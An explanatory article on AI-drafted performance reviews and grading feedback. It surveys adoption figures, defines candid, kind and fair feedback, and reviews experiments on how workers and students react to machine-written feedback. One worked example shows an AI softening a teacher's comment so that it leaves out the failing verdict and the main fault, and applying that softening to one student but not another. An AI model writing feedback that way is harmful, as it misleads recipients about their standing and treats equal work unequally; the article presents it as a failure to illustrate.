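# AI-written performance feedback: making it honest, kind and fair

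## What AI performance feedback is and where it is used

Performance feedback is information that a person (the recipient) receives about how well they did a piece of work or a job, with or without a score. Examples include a teacher's comments on an essay, an annual staff appraisal and a supervisor's notes on a recorded customer call. People used to write all of it. Software now produces some of it, and increasingly that software is a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can read work and write comments or scores.

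In a typical office case, a manager with a dozen reviews to write pastes an employee's objectives and some notes into a chatbot and asks for a draft. The chatbot returns a few smooth paragraphs on strengths, weaknesses and development needs. The manager changes a word or two, and the employee reads the result as her annual review. Korn Ferry's *Is AI Mucking Up Performance Reviews?* (2025), an article from a large consulting firm, opens with such an employee, who is unnamed and may be a composite. She thought she had exceeded all her goals, and she had volunteered for key assignments, but the review scarcely mentioned any of it. She could not have told from the review whether the manager had left her achievements out of the notes, the AI had dropped them, or the manager had never thought much of them.

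### Four jobs an AI can do

In performance feedback, AI can collect evidence about the work, score the work, draft the text, or deliver the feedback to the recipient. One product often does several of these jobs, but they go wrong in different ways.

Citi's Performance Assist, for example, collects data from across the bank and uses it to draft evaluations, according to Dellarocas (2026), in *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews*. In McKinsey's *Can generative AI help you deliver better feedback?*, Bryan Hancock, a partner at the consultancy, rejects the idea of AI generating the review itself but sees a use for it with the notes from his conversations with the 15 or so people who know a colleague best. Where staff talk to customers, as in a call centre, the conversation is itself the evidence. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025),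 by the trade-union body TUAC, summarises a survey of managers and puts the share of US firms that monitor workers' conversations at 55%, though not all such monitoring uses AI.

Performance data collection fails when it leaves out relevant facts. David Farris of Korn Ferry gives the example of a system that shows an employee missing her sales goals but has no record that her employer had moved her to a special assignment for three months.

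Scoring means turning the work into a number or a category. Automated scoring was in use well before LLMs. In 1999 the Educational Testing Service, the American organisation behind the GRE, began using a program called e-rater alongside human readers to score admission-test essays. Companies also use AI tools to rate staff on metrics such as sales and engagement, Korn Ferry reports. Some employers forbid AI scoring. JPMorgan lets managers use an internal chatbot to help with evaluations, but its guidelines bar them from using it to assign performance scores or decide promotions, according to Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025). UNC Charlotte's *What Not to Do When Using AI for Employee Evaluations* (2026), a short list for managers at the American university, similarly reserves ratings for the manager's own judgment.

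The JPMorgan chatbot is also a clear example of drafting, the job that gets the most attention because it most obviously saves time. Boston Consulting Group has reported that AI drafting can cut the time spent writing reviews by up to 40%, according to Raconteur, a British business magazine. That is the firm's own figure, and it doesn't measure whether the reviews got better.

Delivery is the hardest job to illustrate with a pure office example, but Accenture's "fast feedback" tool comes close. According to Dave Zielinski, writing in 2024 for SHRM, the American association of human-resources (HR) professionals, the tool prompts employees to comment on colleagues they work with regularly. The employee picks a tone and adds remarks, and the system writes a complete performance summary, which it can file automatically in Workday, the company's HR software. A person still starts the process,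 but nobody has to pass the feedback on to the recipient or be present when they read it.

Dellarocas, a professor of information systems at Boston University, thinks most companies are wrong to have AI draft performance reviews. He argues that managers have long described identical performance in very different ways and relied on patchy memory. AI drafting doesn't fix the patchy memory, and it makes every review fluent and confident, so readers lose the clues, such as vagueness and stock praise, that used to reveal a careless review. He would rather have the AI find evidence, such as the memo in which an employee caught a flawed assumption, and leave the manager to read it. This is an opinion piece without an experiment behind it, and a search tool can miss things too. But the point about lost clues seems right, and it fits the opening case, where the polish didn't show what the text had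 left out.

Errors also carry over from one task to the next. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Bloomberg Government that machines lack the judgment to separate fair criticism from unfair, or relevant facts from irrelevant ones. A manager who knows that two colleagues are feuding can discount what one writes about the other. An LLM that sees only the comment may well repeat the complaint in better prose. Lauren Hicks, a lawyer who represents employers, says that promotions, bonuses and layoffs all draw on the evaluation, so if it is biased, each of them "inherits that bias".

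### How common it is in late 2026

Published figures range from 13% to 91%, mostly because the surveys count different things. Companies with a commercial interest ran many of these surveys.

About 13% of organisations use AI in their review process, according to SHRM data reported by the Wall Street Journal. Business Report's *How AI can polish performance reviews, or undermine them* repeats the figure and cautions that informal use may be higher. A separate SHRM survey, *The State of AI in HR 2026*, asked HR professionals in December 2025 about AI in their departments generally. It found that 39% had adopted some, mostly for recruiting. (SHRM gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.) Small and midsize employers used AI for performance management more often than the very largest did. Of the respondents, 56% said they do not formally measure whether their AI investments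 succeed.

Surveys of individual managers give higher numbers. In October 2026, TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* reported that 33% of 1,000 managers surveyed by the company Headway had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review. TechRadar called this a small drop from 41% in a similar survey a year before. The 41% matches a figure in *When AI Sends the Layoff Email* by ZeroBounce, which sells email software. ZeroBounce surveyed only 250 managers and asked a different question, whether they had used AI "to draft or revise" a review. Because the questions differed and even a perfectly random sample of 250 has a margin of error of about six percentage points, the two results are not reliable evidence of a trend.

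The 91% figure comes from *Half of Managers Use AI to Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* (2025), a survey of more than 1,300 US managers that the careers website ResumeBuilder.com commissioned in June 2025. HR Dive reported that the figure is the share of managers already using AI at work who use it for performance assessments. More than one in five of those using AI to manage people said they frequently let it make final decisions without human input. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) cautioned that the data do not show how managers use the tools. A manager who tidies review notes with AI and one who asks ChatGPT whom to lay off would both count as users.

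Some managers use AI tools that their employer doesn't control. The Predictive Index, another vendor, surveyed 399 managers in 2026, and 44% said they had entered employees' names and performance details into public AI tools. CIO Dive reported that only 45% of the organisations in the survey had a formal written policy on AI in performance management.

Employees' suspicions are a poor guide to actual AI use. In ZeroBounce's survey, 26% of employees suspected they had received an AI-written review. People Matters' *72% of employees suspect their managers use AI to evaluate performance* reports a survey of 1,365 employees around the world by Kickresume, which sells software for writing CVs. Evaluating someone with AI covers more than writing their review with it, which explains some of the gap between the two figures, but probably not all of it.

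Pollsters and public bodies with no feedback tools to sell have mostly measured broader categories than AI-written feedback. Gallup found that 36% of managers frequently used AI for work of any kind in the second quarter of 2026, up from 15% in 2023. The OECD surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries about "algorithmic management", or software that automates or supports managers' tasks. Tools that evaluate workers were present in about 90% of firms in the United States, 35% on average in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 11% in Japan. This category includes target-setting and performance leaderboards, and much of it involves no AI. Estimates within the European Union also vary with the definition used. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) cites one survey in which 14.5% of firms use algorithmic management and two others in which it affects 42.3% and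 51.3% of workers.

As of late 2026, probably about one in eight employers has made AI part of its review process, and perhaps a third of managers have used it at least once for feedback or a review. The estimate for managers is based on company surveys and could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low. Neither estimate includes teachers who mark with AI.

### Terms for judging feedback

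Formative feedback is there to help someone improve: "your second paragraph repeats the first, so cut it." Summative feedback records a verdict, such as a grade of C or a rating of "meets expectations". An annual review usually contains both, which causes trouble. Bryan Ackermann of Korn Ferry complains that companies treat reviews as a grading exercise when the purpose is to develop people, yet the same document helps to settle pay and promotion. A recipient who is scanning for the verdict may not take in the advice. (Feedback can also lower performance outright.)

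A rubric is a written list of criteria with a description of each level of quality. For a support call, one criterion might assign level 1 to an agent who never identifies the caller's problem and level 3 to an agent who identifies it and checks with the caller. Two raters who disagree can at least use the rubric to find which criteria they scored differently.

Raters make characteristic errors, and two of them matter for AI. Leniency is a tendency to give higher ratings than the work deserves. Centrality is a tendency to cluster ratings around the middle of the scale. Suppose three essays deserve 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. A lenient rater might give them 4, 7 and 10, and a central rater might give them 4, 5 and 6. Both raters give the weakest essay two points too many. But the central rater also gives the strongest essay two points too few, so the average is still correct, and anyone who checks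 only the average will miss both errors.

Researchers use effect sizes to compare results across studies that use different scales. One version, called g, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If students who got comments average 75 on a test, students who got none average 70, and the standard deviation is 10, then g is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student who got comments would score higher than about 69% of those who got none.

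### Candour, kindness and fairness

People who build or buy these systems tend to want feedback that is honest, kind and fair. Each of those terms needs a testable definition.

Candour means leaving the recipient with a true belief about the quality of the work. You can test this by asking recipients, after they read the feedback, what grade or rating they think the work earned, and comparing their answer with the actual one. UNC Charlotte tells managers not to let AI "inflate or embellish performance", but a review with no false sentences can still mislead by leaving things out.

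Kind feedback causes no avoidable hurt and gives the recipient a usable way forward. Hurt is avoidable if different wording would remove it and leave the recipient with the same true belief, as when feedback is sarcastic. Disappointment at a failing mark is mostly unavoidable, and a system should not lose points for causing it. The way forward is usable if the recipient can name something specific to do next.

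Fairness means that equal work gets equal judgment and equally useful criticism. An evaluator can check this by submitting the same work under different names and comparing both the scores and the comments. The comments matter because two people can receive the same mark even if only one of them is told how to improve.

Managers find it hard to make feedback honest, kind and fair even without AI. Those in a Predictive Index survey said they struggle most with delivering constructive criticism, anticipating the employee's reaction and staying objective, CIO Dive reported. They might understandably want help with these tasks.

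Suppose a student's lab report earns 42 out of 100, and the pass mark is 50. The teacher drafts this comment, "This does not pass yet. You left out how many samples you tested, and your conclusion contradicts your own table. Fix both and resubmit by Friday." The teacher asks an AI to make it gentler, and it returns, "You write clearly and chose an interesting question. A little more detail on your method would make this even stronger." Every word of the new version may be true, but a student who sees only that comment will reasonably think the report has passed, and will learn that it hasn't only after the deadline to resubmit.

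The softened comment leaves out the verdict and the more serious of the two faults, so it is neither candid nor kind. The praise did no harm, since the teacher could have put "you write clearly" in front of the original comment without losing any of it. Now suppose the system softens the comment for this student but not for a classmate with an identical report. Only the classmate knows to resubmit, and comparing their marks would not reveal the problem, because both reports score 42.

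## How employees react to being judged by a machine

Honest, kind and fair feedback does no good if the recipient dismisses it because a machine wrote it. But some people may take the same criticism more calmly from software than from a boss. Researchers have looked for both reactions in call centres, online experiments and imagined appraisals, and their results conflict.

Feedback from an AI usually differs from a manager's in content as well as source. The deployment effect is the effect of feedback actually coming from an AI, which may, for example, catch more errors than a busy manager. The disclosure effect is the effect of telling employees that an AI wrote it. Employees who get AI feedback usually know it, so an employer who compares them with colleagues who get feedback from a manager will measure both effects together. To separate the two, someone has to mislabel the source of some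 of the feedback.

### A call centre that swapped the labels

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) analyses an experiment in which a large Asian financial company tested AI feedback on its debt collectors. The collectors phoned customers who were more than 15 days late with payments on small loans, typically about $2,000 for things like phones and furniture. Experienced managers in a quality-control department normally reviewed the calls and told collectors what they had done wrong.

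For the experiment, the company picked 265 recent hires and divided them at random into four groups of 64 to 69 people. An AI reviewed the calls of two groups, and managers reviewed the calls of the other two. The company told one AI-reviewed group the truth and told the other that a manager was writing its feedback. It also told one manager-reviewed group the truth and told the other that an AI was writing its feedback.

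Every collector made 100 calls a day for a month, working down a randomly assigned list of debtors, and the reviewer checked five of those calls. The collector got a daily email that opened by naming the supposed reviewer. It then listed the passages in which she had made a mistake, such as giving vague information or insulting the customer, and suggested better wording. The managers didn't know that the company was passing off some of their notes as the AI's, so they had no reason to write those notes carelessly.

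The AI was a speech-analysis system from before the spread of LLMs. It turned the recordings into text, measured how far the collector's words were from examples of good practice, and retrieved suggestions from the company's stock of scripts. This table gives the average amount each collector brought in per day, in local currency:

| Who really reviewed the calls | Company said "AI" | Company said "manager" |
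|---|---|---|
| AI | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| Manager | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Comparing the two rows gives the deployment effect. Among collectors who believed an AI was reviewing them, those who actually received AI feedback brought in 12.2% more (11,212 against 9,994). Among those who believed a manager was reviewing them, the gain was 13.3%. Tong and colleagues put the pooled effect at 12.9%.

Comparing the two columns shows the disclosure effect. The AI label led to a drop of 5.6% when it was true and 4.7% when it was false, or 5.4% overall.

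The company labelled feedback honestly in only two of the four conditions, where the results were 11,212 with AI feedback and 10,489 with human feedback. AI feedback still did 6.9% better, but honest labelling removed nearly half of its advantage. The best results came from collectors whom the company had deceived about the source of their feedback, but that does not mean employers should deceive staff.

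The AI's feedback seems to have worked better than the managers' because it found more to correct. For the same number of calls, its emails listed about 24 mistakes, compared with 11 in the managers' emails, and offered nearly two fixes per mistake, compared with just over one. Tong and colleagues treat these counts as measures of quality. The extra corrections were probably more than quibbles, since quibbles would be unlikely to raise collections by an eighth. The researchers also counted how many first-week mistakes had disappeared by the fourth week. Collectors with AI feedback had dropped 14 to 18, and those with a manager's feedback only 5 or 6. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because collectors whose reviewer flagged twice as many mistakes also had more to correct.

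In a later survey, collectors who saw the "AI" label on their emails said they trusted the feedback less and worried much more about losing their jobs to a machine. Tong and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to think worse of advice or a decision because an algorithm produced it, whatever its quality. They suspect that the job fears are part of the same bias, since the company meant the AI to train collectors and had no plan to replace them. That seems a little unfair to the collectors, because a footnote in the same paper reports that a quarter of call-centre operators were considering replacing human agents with AI.

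The paper hardly discusses another result from its survey. Collectors whose feedback came from AI, whichever label it carried, scored 4.7 points higher on trust in the feedback's quality than those whose feedback came from a manager. The AI label lowered trust by only 0.8 points on the same scale, far less than a month of useful notes raised it.

The label cost roughly 800 a day among collectors in their first three months and had no detectable effect from the fourth month on. Tong and colleagues think longer-serving staff feel more secure because they have allies in the firm. But each comparison uses only about a quarter of the sample, so the study could have missed a moderate effect among longer-serving collectors.

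The 13% is not a reliable guide to office appraisals. The collectors were 18 to 22 years old and still on probation. Their calls followed known scripts, and their success was measured in money. The human-resources department, not the reviewing managers, decided promotions and dismissals, so the emails were formative feedback. Employees might react very differently to an annual rating that decides their bonus.

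A second field experiment also favours the AI. In *Perceived Fairness of Human Managers Compared with Artificial Intelligence* (Qin, Jia and colleagues, 2023), an AI and human managers carried out structured, data-heavy evaluations of employees. The employees considered the AI both fairer and more accurate than the average manager. Those evaluated by humans performed worse than those evaluated by the AI, but the gap was smaller when staff saw the manager as fair, and a reputation for fairness narrowed it more than accuracy did. Nan Jia and Xueming Luo worked on both field experiments, so the two are not fully independent, and both concern work that produces plenty of data.

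### Volunteers writing for a food bank

In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) studied work that is much harder to score. They recruited Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 1,491 of them volunteered to write a message asking people to donate to a food bank. The researchers told some volunteers that a group of people would judge how effective the message was, and told others that an AI algorithm would. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4. Separately, they offered some volunteers a bonus for good ratings. To measure effort, they timed how long each person spent writing, without announcing it.

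Volunteers who expected human judges and no bonus wrote for just under five minutes. Across the whole sample, having an AI judge instead made no clear difference. People with a bonus wrote for about 23 seconds less under an AI judge, and people without one wrote for 7 seconds less, but neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The effect was clearer when Abel and colleagues split the volunteers by commitment to the cause, as they had planned before collecting the data. Everyone had rated, from 0 to 100, how far the US government should prioritize food shortages over other social problems. Among those below the median score of 80, AI evaluation cut writing time by 36 seconds without a bonus and 40 seconds with one, a drop of 11 to 14%. It had no detectable effect on the more committed half. The bonus made people write for longer, by about 42 seconds when humans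 were judging, but it did not narrow the gap in writing time between human and AI evaluation.

People spent less time writing when told that an AI would judge their work, but their writing did not always get worse. Human raters scored the unpaid volunteers, who were less committed, about 3.5 points lower out of 100 in that case. The raters found no clear drop in the paid group, although its writing time fell just as much.

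Volunteers who expected an AI judge thought it less able to pick out effective messages, by about one point on a ten-point scale, and also less fair and less transparent. Abel and colleagues call doubt about the AI's ability the main reason for the lost effort, and it is the strongest of the three reasons they tested. But when they adjust for it statistically, the gap among less committed volunteers without a bonus shrinks only from 41 seconds to 31, which leaves about three quarters of the effect unexplained. The committed volunteers doubted the AI about as much as the others did, but they went on writing.

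Telling people that a machine looks for a moving appeal may not reassure those who doubt it can recognise one. Half of the unpaid volunteers with an AI judge read that it was instructed to be "human-like" and to consider how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable the message was. Far more of them than of the other half expected emotional language and anecdotes to score well, but they did not rate the AI as fairer or more capable, and they did not write for longer.

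The volunteers did their writing before they received any feedback, so they could only go on what they already thought of AI. The debt collectors in the call centre, by contrast, got a new email every day and could see whether its suggestions worked.

### Criticism

One might expect a machine to have an advantage in delivering bad news, because people can suspect a manager of holding a grudge but would find it odd to suspect a program of one. Wang, Long and colleagues (2024) tested this in four experiments in China, reported in *A Human-Machine Comparative Study on Employee Motivation for Performance Improvement*.

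In the first, 128 people imagined working in call-centre sales. All read the same message, which placed them among the weaker performers in their department. Those who read it as coming from an AI reported more motivation to improve than those who read it as coming from a sales manager (5.49 against 4.94 on a seven-point scale, an effect size of about 0.4).

The second experiment gave 160 employees a small piece of real work first. Half of them forecast a product's sales, which the researchers called an objective task. The other half explained how they would resolve a conflict at work, which they called a subjective one. A couple of minutes later everyone learned, falsely, that they had done worse than 80% of their colleagues. These were the average levels of motivation to improve:

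| Task | Criticism from a human evaluator | Criticism from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales forecast (objective) | 4.60 | 5.71 |
| Workplace conflict (subjective) | 6.13 | 5.63 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that AI criticism motivates people more on objective tasks and human criticism motivates them more on subjective ones. The comparison within each row supports that, but the columns suggest that the type of task matters mainly for human criticism. The human evaluator's scores differ by a point and a half between tasks, while the AI's hardly change. People seem to have taken a human critic very seriously on how to handle colleagues and much less seriously on how to forecast sales, while taking the AI about equally seriously on both.

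The third experiment traced the pattern to whether people blamed themselves. People wanted to improve when they put the criticism down to their own shortcomings, and how readily they blamed themselves depended on the combination of critic and task. In the fourth experiment, the researchers based the criticism on people's real performance, and the pattern held. All the experiments measured motivation with two questions about wanting to do better, which don't show whether people did anything to improve in the following weeks.

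Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback*, ran three experiments, two in China and one in the United States, with 772 employees. Participants learned from either their immediate supervisor or an AI system that their work ranked in the bottom 30%. In all three experiments the supervisor's criticism caused more shame. The AI's criticism did more damage to people's confidence in their ability to do the job. The gap in confidence was widest among the Americans, who scored 2.63 out of 5 after criticism from the AI and 3.45 after the same criticism from a supervisor.

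Li and colleagues argue that people find an AI's judgment harder to dismiss because they see it as objective. Their third experiment gives this some support. Before being criticized, participants took a quiz about AI and were given an invented score that placed them above either 90% or only 10% of test-takers. Those led to think they knew a lot about AI were clearly less confident after criticism from the AI than from the supervisor (2.40 against 3.07). Among those led to think they knew little, the source made almost no difference to confidence.

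People who felt shame or lost confidence were more inclined to withdraw from work, for example by thinking about not turning up. Criticism from a supervisor increased this inclination through shame, and criticism from an AI increased it through lost confidence. In the two experiments that measured withdrawal, these indirect effects were nearly equal and in opposite directions (0.10 against 0.12 among the Americans, 0.09 against 0.08 among the Chinese). On that evidence, neither source is safer for delivering bad news.

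One explanation for the shame is face, a person's standing in the eyes of others. *The Effect of Feedback Valence and Feedback Source on Employee Feedback Adoption*, a study based on Chinese theories of face, cites earlier findings that employees lose less face when negative advice comes from an AI, and rarely resist that advice. The American results suggest that the difference in shame is not limited to China.

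*Shame or Anger?* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that criticism from leaders produces shame and criticism from AI produces anger. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than for the second. In the experiment, 265 Chinese employees read about a fictional worker, Chen Yu, who had underperformed and got a bad report from either a leader or an AI evaluation system called AX-300. They then rated how Chen Yu would feel. Shame averaged 3.57 out of 5 with the leader and 2.88 with the AI, while anger averaged 2.05 with the leader and 2.25 with the AI. Both anger averages are below the scale's midpoint of 3, so participants in both groups tended to disagree that Chen Yu would be angry.

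The paper gives effect sizes of 0.78 for shame and 0.76 for anger, but these appear to be a mistake because they match the spread of the scores. Calculated from the averages, the effect size is about 0.89 for shame and only 0.27 for anger.

Liao and colleagues also surveyed 659 employees at nine Chinese companies. Those who reported more criticism from AI systems reported more anger, and the angrier ones said they tried to reduce the demands of their work. Those who reported more criticism from leaders reported more shame, and the more ashamed ones said they tried to learn and take on more. The survey can't show which came first. The correlation between anger and cutting back was 0.88, so high that the two sets of questions may largely have measured the same thing.

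Among these online experiments, only the food-bank study measured what people did after a bad result. A week after the writing task, Abel and colleagues told the volunteers whether their message had rated above or below the median and invited them to write a campaign slogan for no pay. Among volunteers who had never had a bonus, those the AI rated below the median spent 12.6 seconds less on the slogan than those human raters placed there, a drop of about a fifth. Abel and colleagues treat this difference as statistically significant, but its standard error, a measure of chance variation in the estimate, is 7.65 seconds, so it falls just short of the lenient 10% threshold. After above-median results, the two groups spent similar amounts of time. Volunteers who got these results also thought better of whoever had judged them, though they still thought the AI less fair and less effective than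 human raters.

### When a manager stays involved

In offices, a manager usually stands between the AI and the recipient. Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine getting an excerpt from a performance review. It praised them for meeting deadlines and asked them to pay more attention to joint discussions. Everyone read the same text. Only the description of how the manager had produced it varied, and participants rated their reactions from 1 to 7:

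| How the manager produced the text | Work motivation | Willing to correct the mistake | Would go to the manager with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote it personally | 4.79 | 6.02 | 5.31 |
| Wrote it, then refined it with AI | 4.68 | 5.56 | 4.82 |
| Reviewed and approved an AI draft | 4.30 | 5.18 | 4.57 |
| Used AI text without changes | 3.66 | 4.43 | 3.43 |

Unchanged AI text did worse than the manager's own text on eight of the nine reactions the researchers measured, all except how much people would brood over the feedback. Reactions to reviews that the manager wrote and then polished with AI did not differ significantly from reactions to reviews written without AI. However, the polished reviews had lower averages on every measure, and with only about 50 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest negative effect. Approving an AI draft, rather than passing it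 on untouched, mainly helped the relationship. Participants felt closer to the manager and more willing to ask for help, but the difference in motivation was not significant.

The design makes it hard to tell dislike of AI from dislike of a careless boss. A manager who sends an AI's text unchanged has put in little effort, and employees might feel much the same about one who copied last year's review. In the food-bank study, Abel and colleagues asked the people who rated the messages whether they would donate less to a charity that used AI to choose its appeals. Of the 292 who said they would, 40% cited inauthenticity and 19% cited laziness or low effort. They were potential donors, so their answers are only indirect evidence about employees.

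Only 64% of the Hungarian participants could correctly say afterwards how the manager had produced the text, and the differences were larger among those who could. A vague line about AI at the bottom of a real review might therefore have less effect than these averages suggest, because many people would miss it.

Tong and colleagues cite another field experiment, by Jia, Luo, Fang and Xu, in which managers with strong interpersonal skills delivered AI-generated feedback more effectively than the AI did on its own.

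### Can one explanation fit the results?

One possible explanation for these mixed reactions is that people accept a machine's judgment of work with a measurable result but resist its judgment of work that calls for taste or feeling. Bad news may increase that resistance, and a manager's involvement may reduce it.

The type of task explains much of the difference in how people react. Employees thought the AI was fairer than the average manager when the evaluation was structured, but volunteers thought it was less fair than human judges when the work was an emotional appeal. The crossover in the second experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this pattern, as does older research showing that people rely on algorithms more when there is an outside standard of accuracy, as in sports predictions.

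Several results do not fit, however. Debt collection is highly measurable work, yet the AI label still lowered collections by 5%. Wang and colleagues adapted the scenario for their first experiment from that study, and in their version the AI label raised motivation. The kind of task can't explain opposite results in such similar settings. One possible reason is that the real collectors had jobs to lose. Another is that they got detailed corrections every day, while the imaginary salespeople got a single verdict with no details. Or the AI label may make people say they are more motivated without making them perform better.

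The third experiment by Li and colleagues also fits the theory poorly. Participants suggested ideas for a workplace coffee area, which is surely a subjective task. Criticism from an AI lowered their confidence more than criticism from a supervisor did. It should have had little effect if people discounted an AI's opinion of creative work.

There is little evidence on whether employees react differently to good and bad news from a machine, because most of these experiments delivered only criticism. Abel and colleagues found their largest difference in slogan-writing after bad news, but that difference was uncertain. They also cite work by Margalit and Raviv (2024) in which praise from an AI manager didn't give workers the lift that praise from a human did, which would mean the machine's weakness is in giving good news. None of these studies varied both the task and whether the feedback was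 good or bad while measuring real work.

No study here clearly contradicts the idea that a human presence helps. But the only evidence for it is one imagined scenario with small groups and one field experiment about managers with particular skills. Neither shows that a manager's routine click on "approve" would help.

Separating the effect of the label from the effect of the feedback's content resolves more of the conflict than any of these. The scenario experiments mostly gave every participant the same words, so they could measure the effect of the label but not the benefit of better feedback, which was the main finding from the call centre. The results for the debt collectors, the less committed volunteers and the Hungarian employees all suggest that people respond somewhat worse when they believe a machine is judging them. The call centre results show that better content can more than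 make up for this. Only the results for objective tasks from Wang and colleagues clearly go against the pattern.

Later studies offer little support for the view of Tong and colleagues, whose data date from 2020 or earlier, that the aversion could fade with familiarity. In the summer of 2025, volunteers who used AI several times a week rated its judgment more highly than others did, but they put no more effort into writing for it. In the Hungarian experiment, anxiety about AI barely affected reactions to the different labels, so reassuring nervous employees may not achieve much either.

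The label effect looks much smaller when something real is at stake. The biggest gap that Marót and colleagues found between two labels was 1.46 standard deviations, and they warn that imagined scenarios may overstate what would happen at work. In the call centre, the AI label lowered daily collections by about 600, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations based on collections in the month before the experiment. Among the less committed volunteers, the loss of writing time was closer to 0.2 standard deviations. The outcomes differ too much for a strict comparison, but what people did changed much less than what they said they would feel. None of these experiments gave employees an annual review written by an LLM and then measured their work, so it is still unknown how large either effect would be when an appraisal helps to set someone's pay.

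## How students react to and learn from machine feedback

Researchers can study feedback more easily in education than at work, because students often hand in a draft, get comments, revise the draft and receive a mark. Researchers can therefore ask separately whether students like and trust feedback from an AI and whether they learn from it. The answers can differ, because a student may enjoy a comment that doesn't improve her next essay or resent one that does.

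### AI feedback compared with human feedback

The broadest evidence on both questions comes from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, collected 41 studies with 4,813 students that compared feedback from software with feedback from a teacher or a fellow student. In this table a positive effect size favours the AI:

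| Outcome | Pooled effect (g) | 95% confidence interval | Likely range for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance after feedback | 0.25 | −0.11 to 0.60 | −0.87 to 1.37 |
| Improvement from before to after | 0.36 | −0.37 to 1.10 | −2.21 to 2.93 |
| Students' opinion of the feedback | −0.20 | −0.67 to 0.27 | −1.56 to 1.16 |

The confidence interval gives the range of averages that fit the data. All three intervals include zero, so there was no statistically significant difference in learning or in opinion. That doesn't show that the two kinds of feedback are equally good. The opinion data, for example, are also consistent with students disliking AI feedback quite a lot. The paper warns against treating a non-significant difference as proof of equality, but it comes close to doing so when it calls the performance result evidence that AI is "no less effective than human feedback".

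The last column matters more to anyone choosing a system. Kaliisa and colleagues estimate that real differences between the studies, rather than chance, account for about 85% of the variation in the opinion results and 94% in the improvement results. With so much variation, the average describes few classrooms. If the next study of opinions landed at the bottom of its likely range, the average student with AI feedback would rate it lower than about 94% of students rate human feedback. At the top of the range, she would rate it higher than about 88% do.

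Some of this variation comes from grouping very different tools. Twenty of the 41 studies used rule-based programs, which mostly correct grammar and wording, and only five used generative AI such as ChatGPT. The researchers searched the literature in January 2024, so they missed nearly all the work on newer LLMs. Thirty-three of the studies were about language and writing.

Kaliisa and colleagues also split the results by who gave the human feedback. AI feedback led to less improvement than feedback from fellow students (g = −0.82) but more than feedback from teachers (g = 0.72). They take this as a sign that teachers give better feedback than students do, but they define a positive number as favouring the AI, so the figures suggest the opposite. Neither figure is significantly different from zero, and both are too uncertain to rank teachers against students.

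### Why other meta-analyses find larger effects

Other meta-analyses report much larger effects for automated feedback. Kaliisa and colleagues cite one by Fleckenstein and colleagues (2023), which covered 20 studies and found an effect of 0.55 on writing, and one by Zhai and Ma (2023), which covered 26 studies and found 0.86. Both examined whether students write better when they use automated writing tools, not whether the tools work better than a teacher.

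In the earlier example, students average 75 with comments and 70 without, a g of 0.5. If the average is 75 whether a teacher or an AI writes the comments, the AI's effect is 0.5 compared with no comments and zero compared with the teacher. The first comparison is relevant to a school where nobody has time to comment on drafts, and the second to a school that is thinking of replacing teachers' comments with AI comments. An effect of about 0.5 is also typical of feedback in general. Wisniewski and colleagues found an average effect of 0.48 across 435 studies of feedback of every kind.

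Comparing students with their own earlier work tends to show even larger effects. Ngo and colleagues (2024) found a medium effect when they compared groups of language learners with each other and a large one when they compared learners before and after using a tool. The before-and-after figure also includes anything else the learners learned in the meantime.

### What students think when they know the source

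Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students*, tested how much knowing the source of feedback changes students' ratings of it. They showed 82 psychology students at a British university three short comments on an answer to a statistics exercise. A teaching assistant wrote one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote another, and the third was the teaching assistant's comment as improved by Claude. The students rated all three from 1 to 5, learned who had written which, and rated them again.

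Before students learned who had written each comment, they rated Claude's comments 4.12 for usefulness and the human assistants' 3.17. Afterwards these ratings barely changed, to 4.03 and 3.25. The only clear drop was in the genuineness rating of Claude's comments, which fell from 4.11 to 3.67 but stayed above the assistants' 3.32. However, students rated human assistants as more credible providers of feedback than the AI, at 4.18 compared with 3.28. The assistant's comment improved by Claude did well on both measures, scoring 3.99 for usefulness after students knew its source and 4.04 for provider credibility.

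Nazaretsky and colleagues used the same procedure in an earlier study (2024), but their students preferred human feedback and rated the AI's feedback lower once they knew its source. The quality of the human feedback may explain the difference. Each assistant in the British study had to comment on 30 students' work every week, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made the comments worse.

A larger study supports the idea that students rely on the source of feedback when its quality doesn't clearly differ. In *Can students judge like experts?*, Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser (2026) used a rubric to assess 979 pieces of feedback and found AI and human feedback comparable in teaching quality. They then compared these expert assessments with the views of 472 science and engineering students. The students' ratings depended largely on how credible they thought the provider was, not on how good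 the feedback was. The pattern was the same across levels of study, genders and subjects.

Students also form beliefs about the source when nobody tells them. Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Expert or Peer?*, gave 273 trainee teachers in Germany a badly written learning goal for a maths lesson, together with one of 30 comments on it. Experts, fellow students and GPT-4 had written ten comments each. The trainees guessed who had written theirs, rated it, and rewrote the goal by following its suggestions. They were poor guessers. Only 36% of those with a GPT-4 comment recognised it as one, when random guessing would give 33%. These are their average ratings for fairness, from 1 to 10:

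| Source | Comments it really wrote | Comments trainees thought it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| LLM | 7.90 | 6.52 |
| Expert | 7.42 | 7.95 |
| Fellow student | 6.61 | 7.43 |

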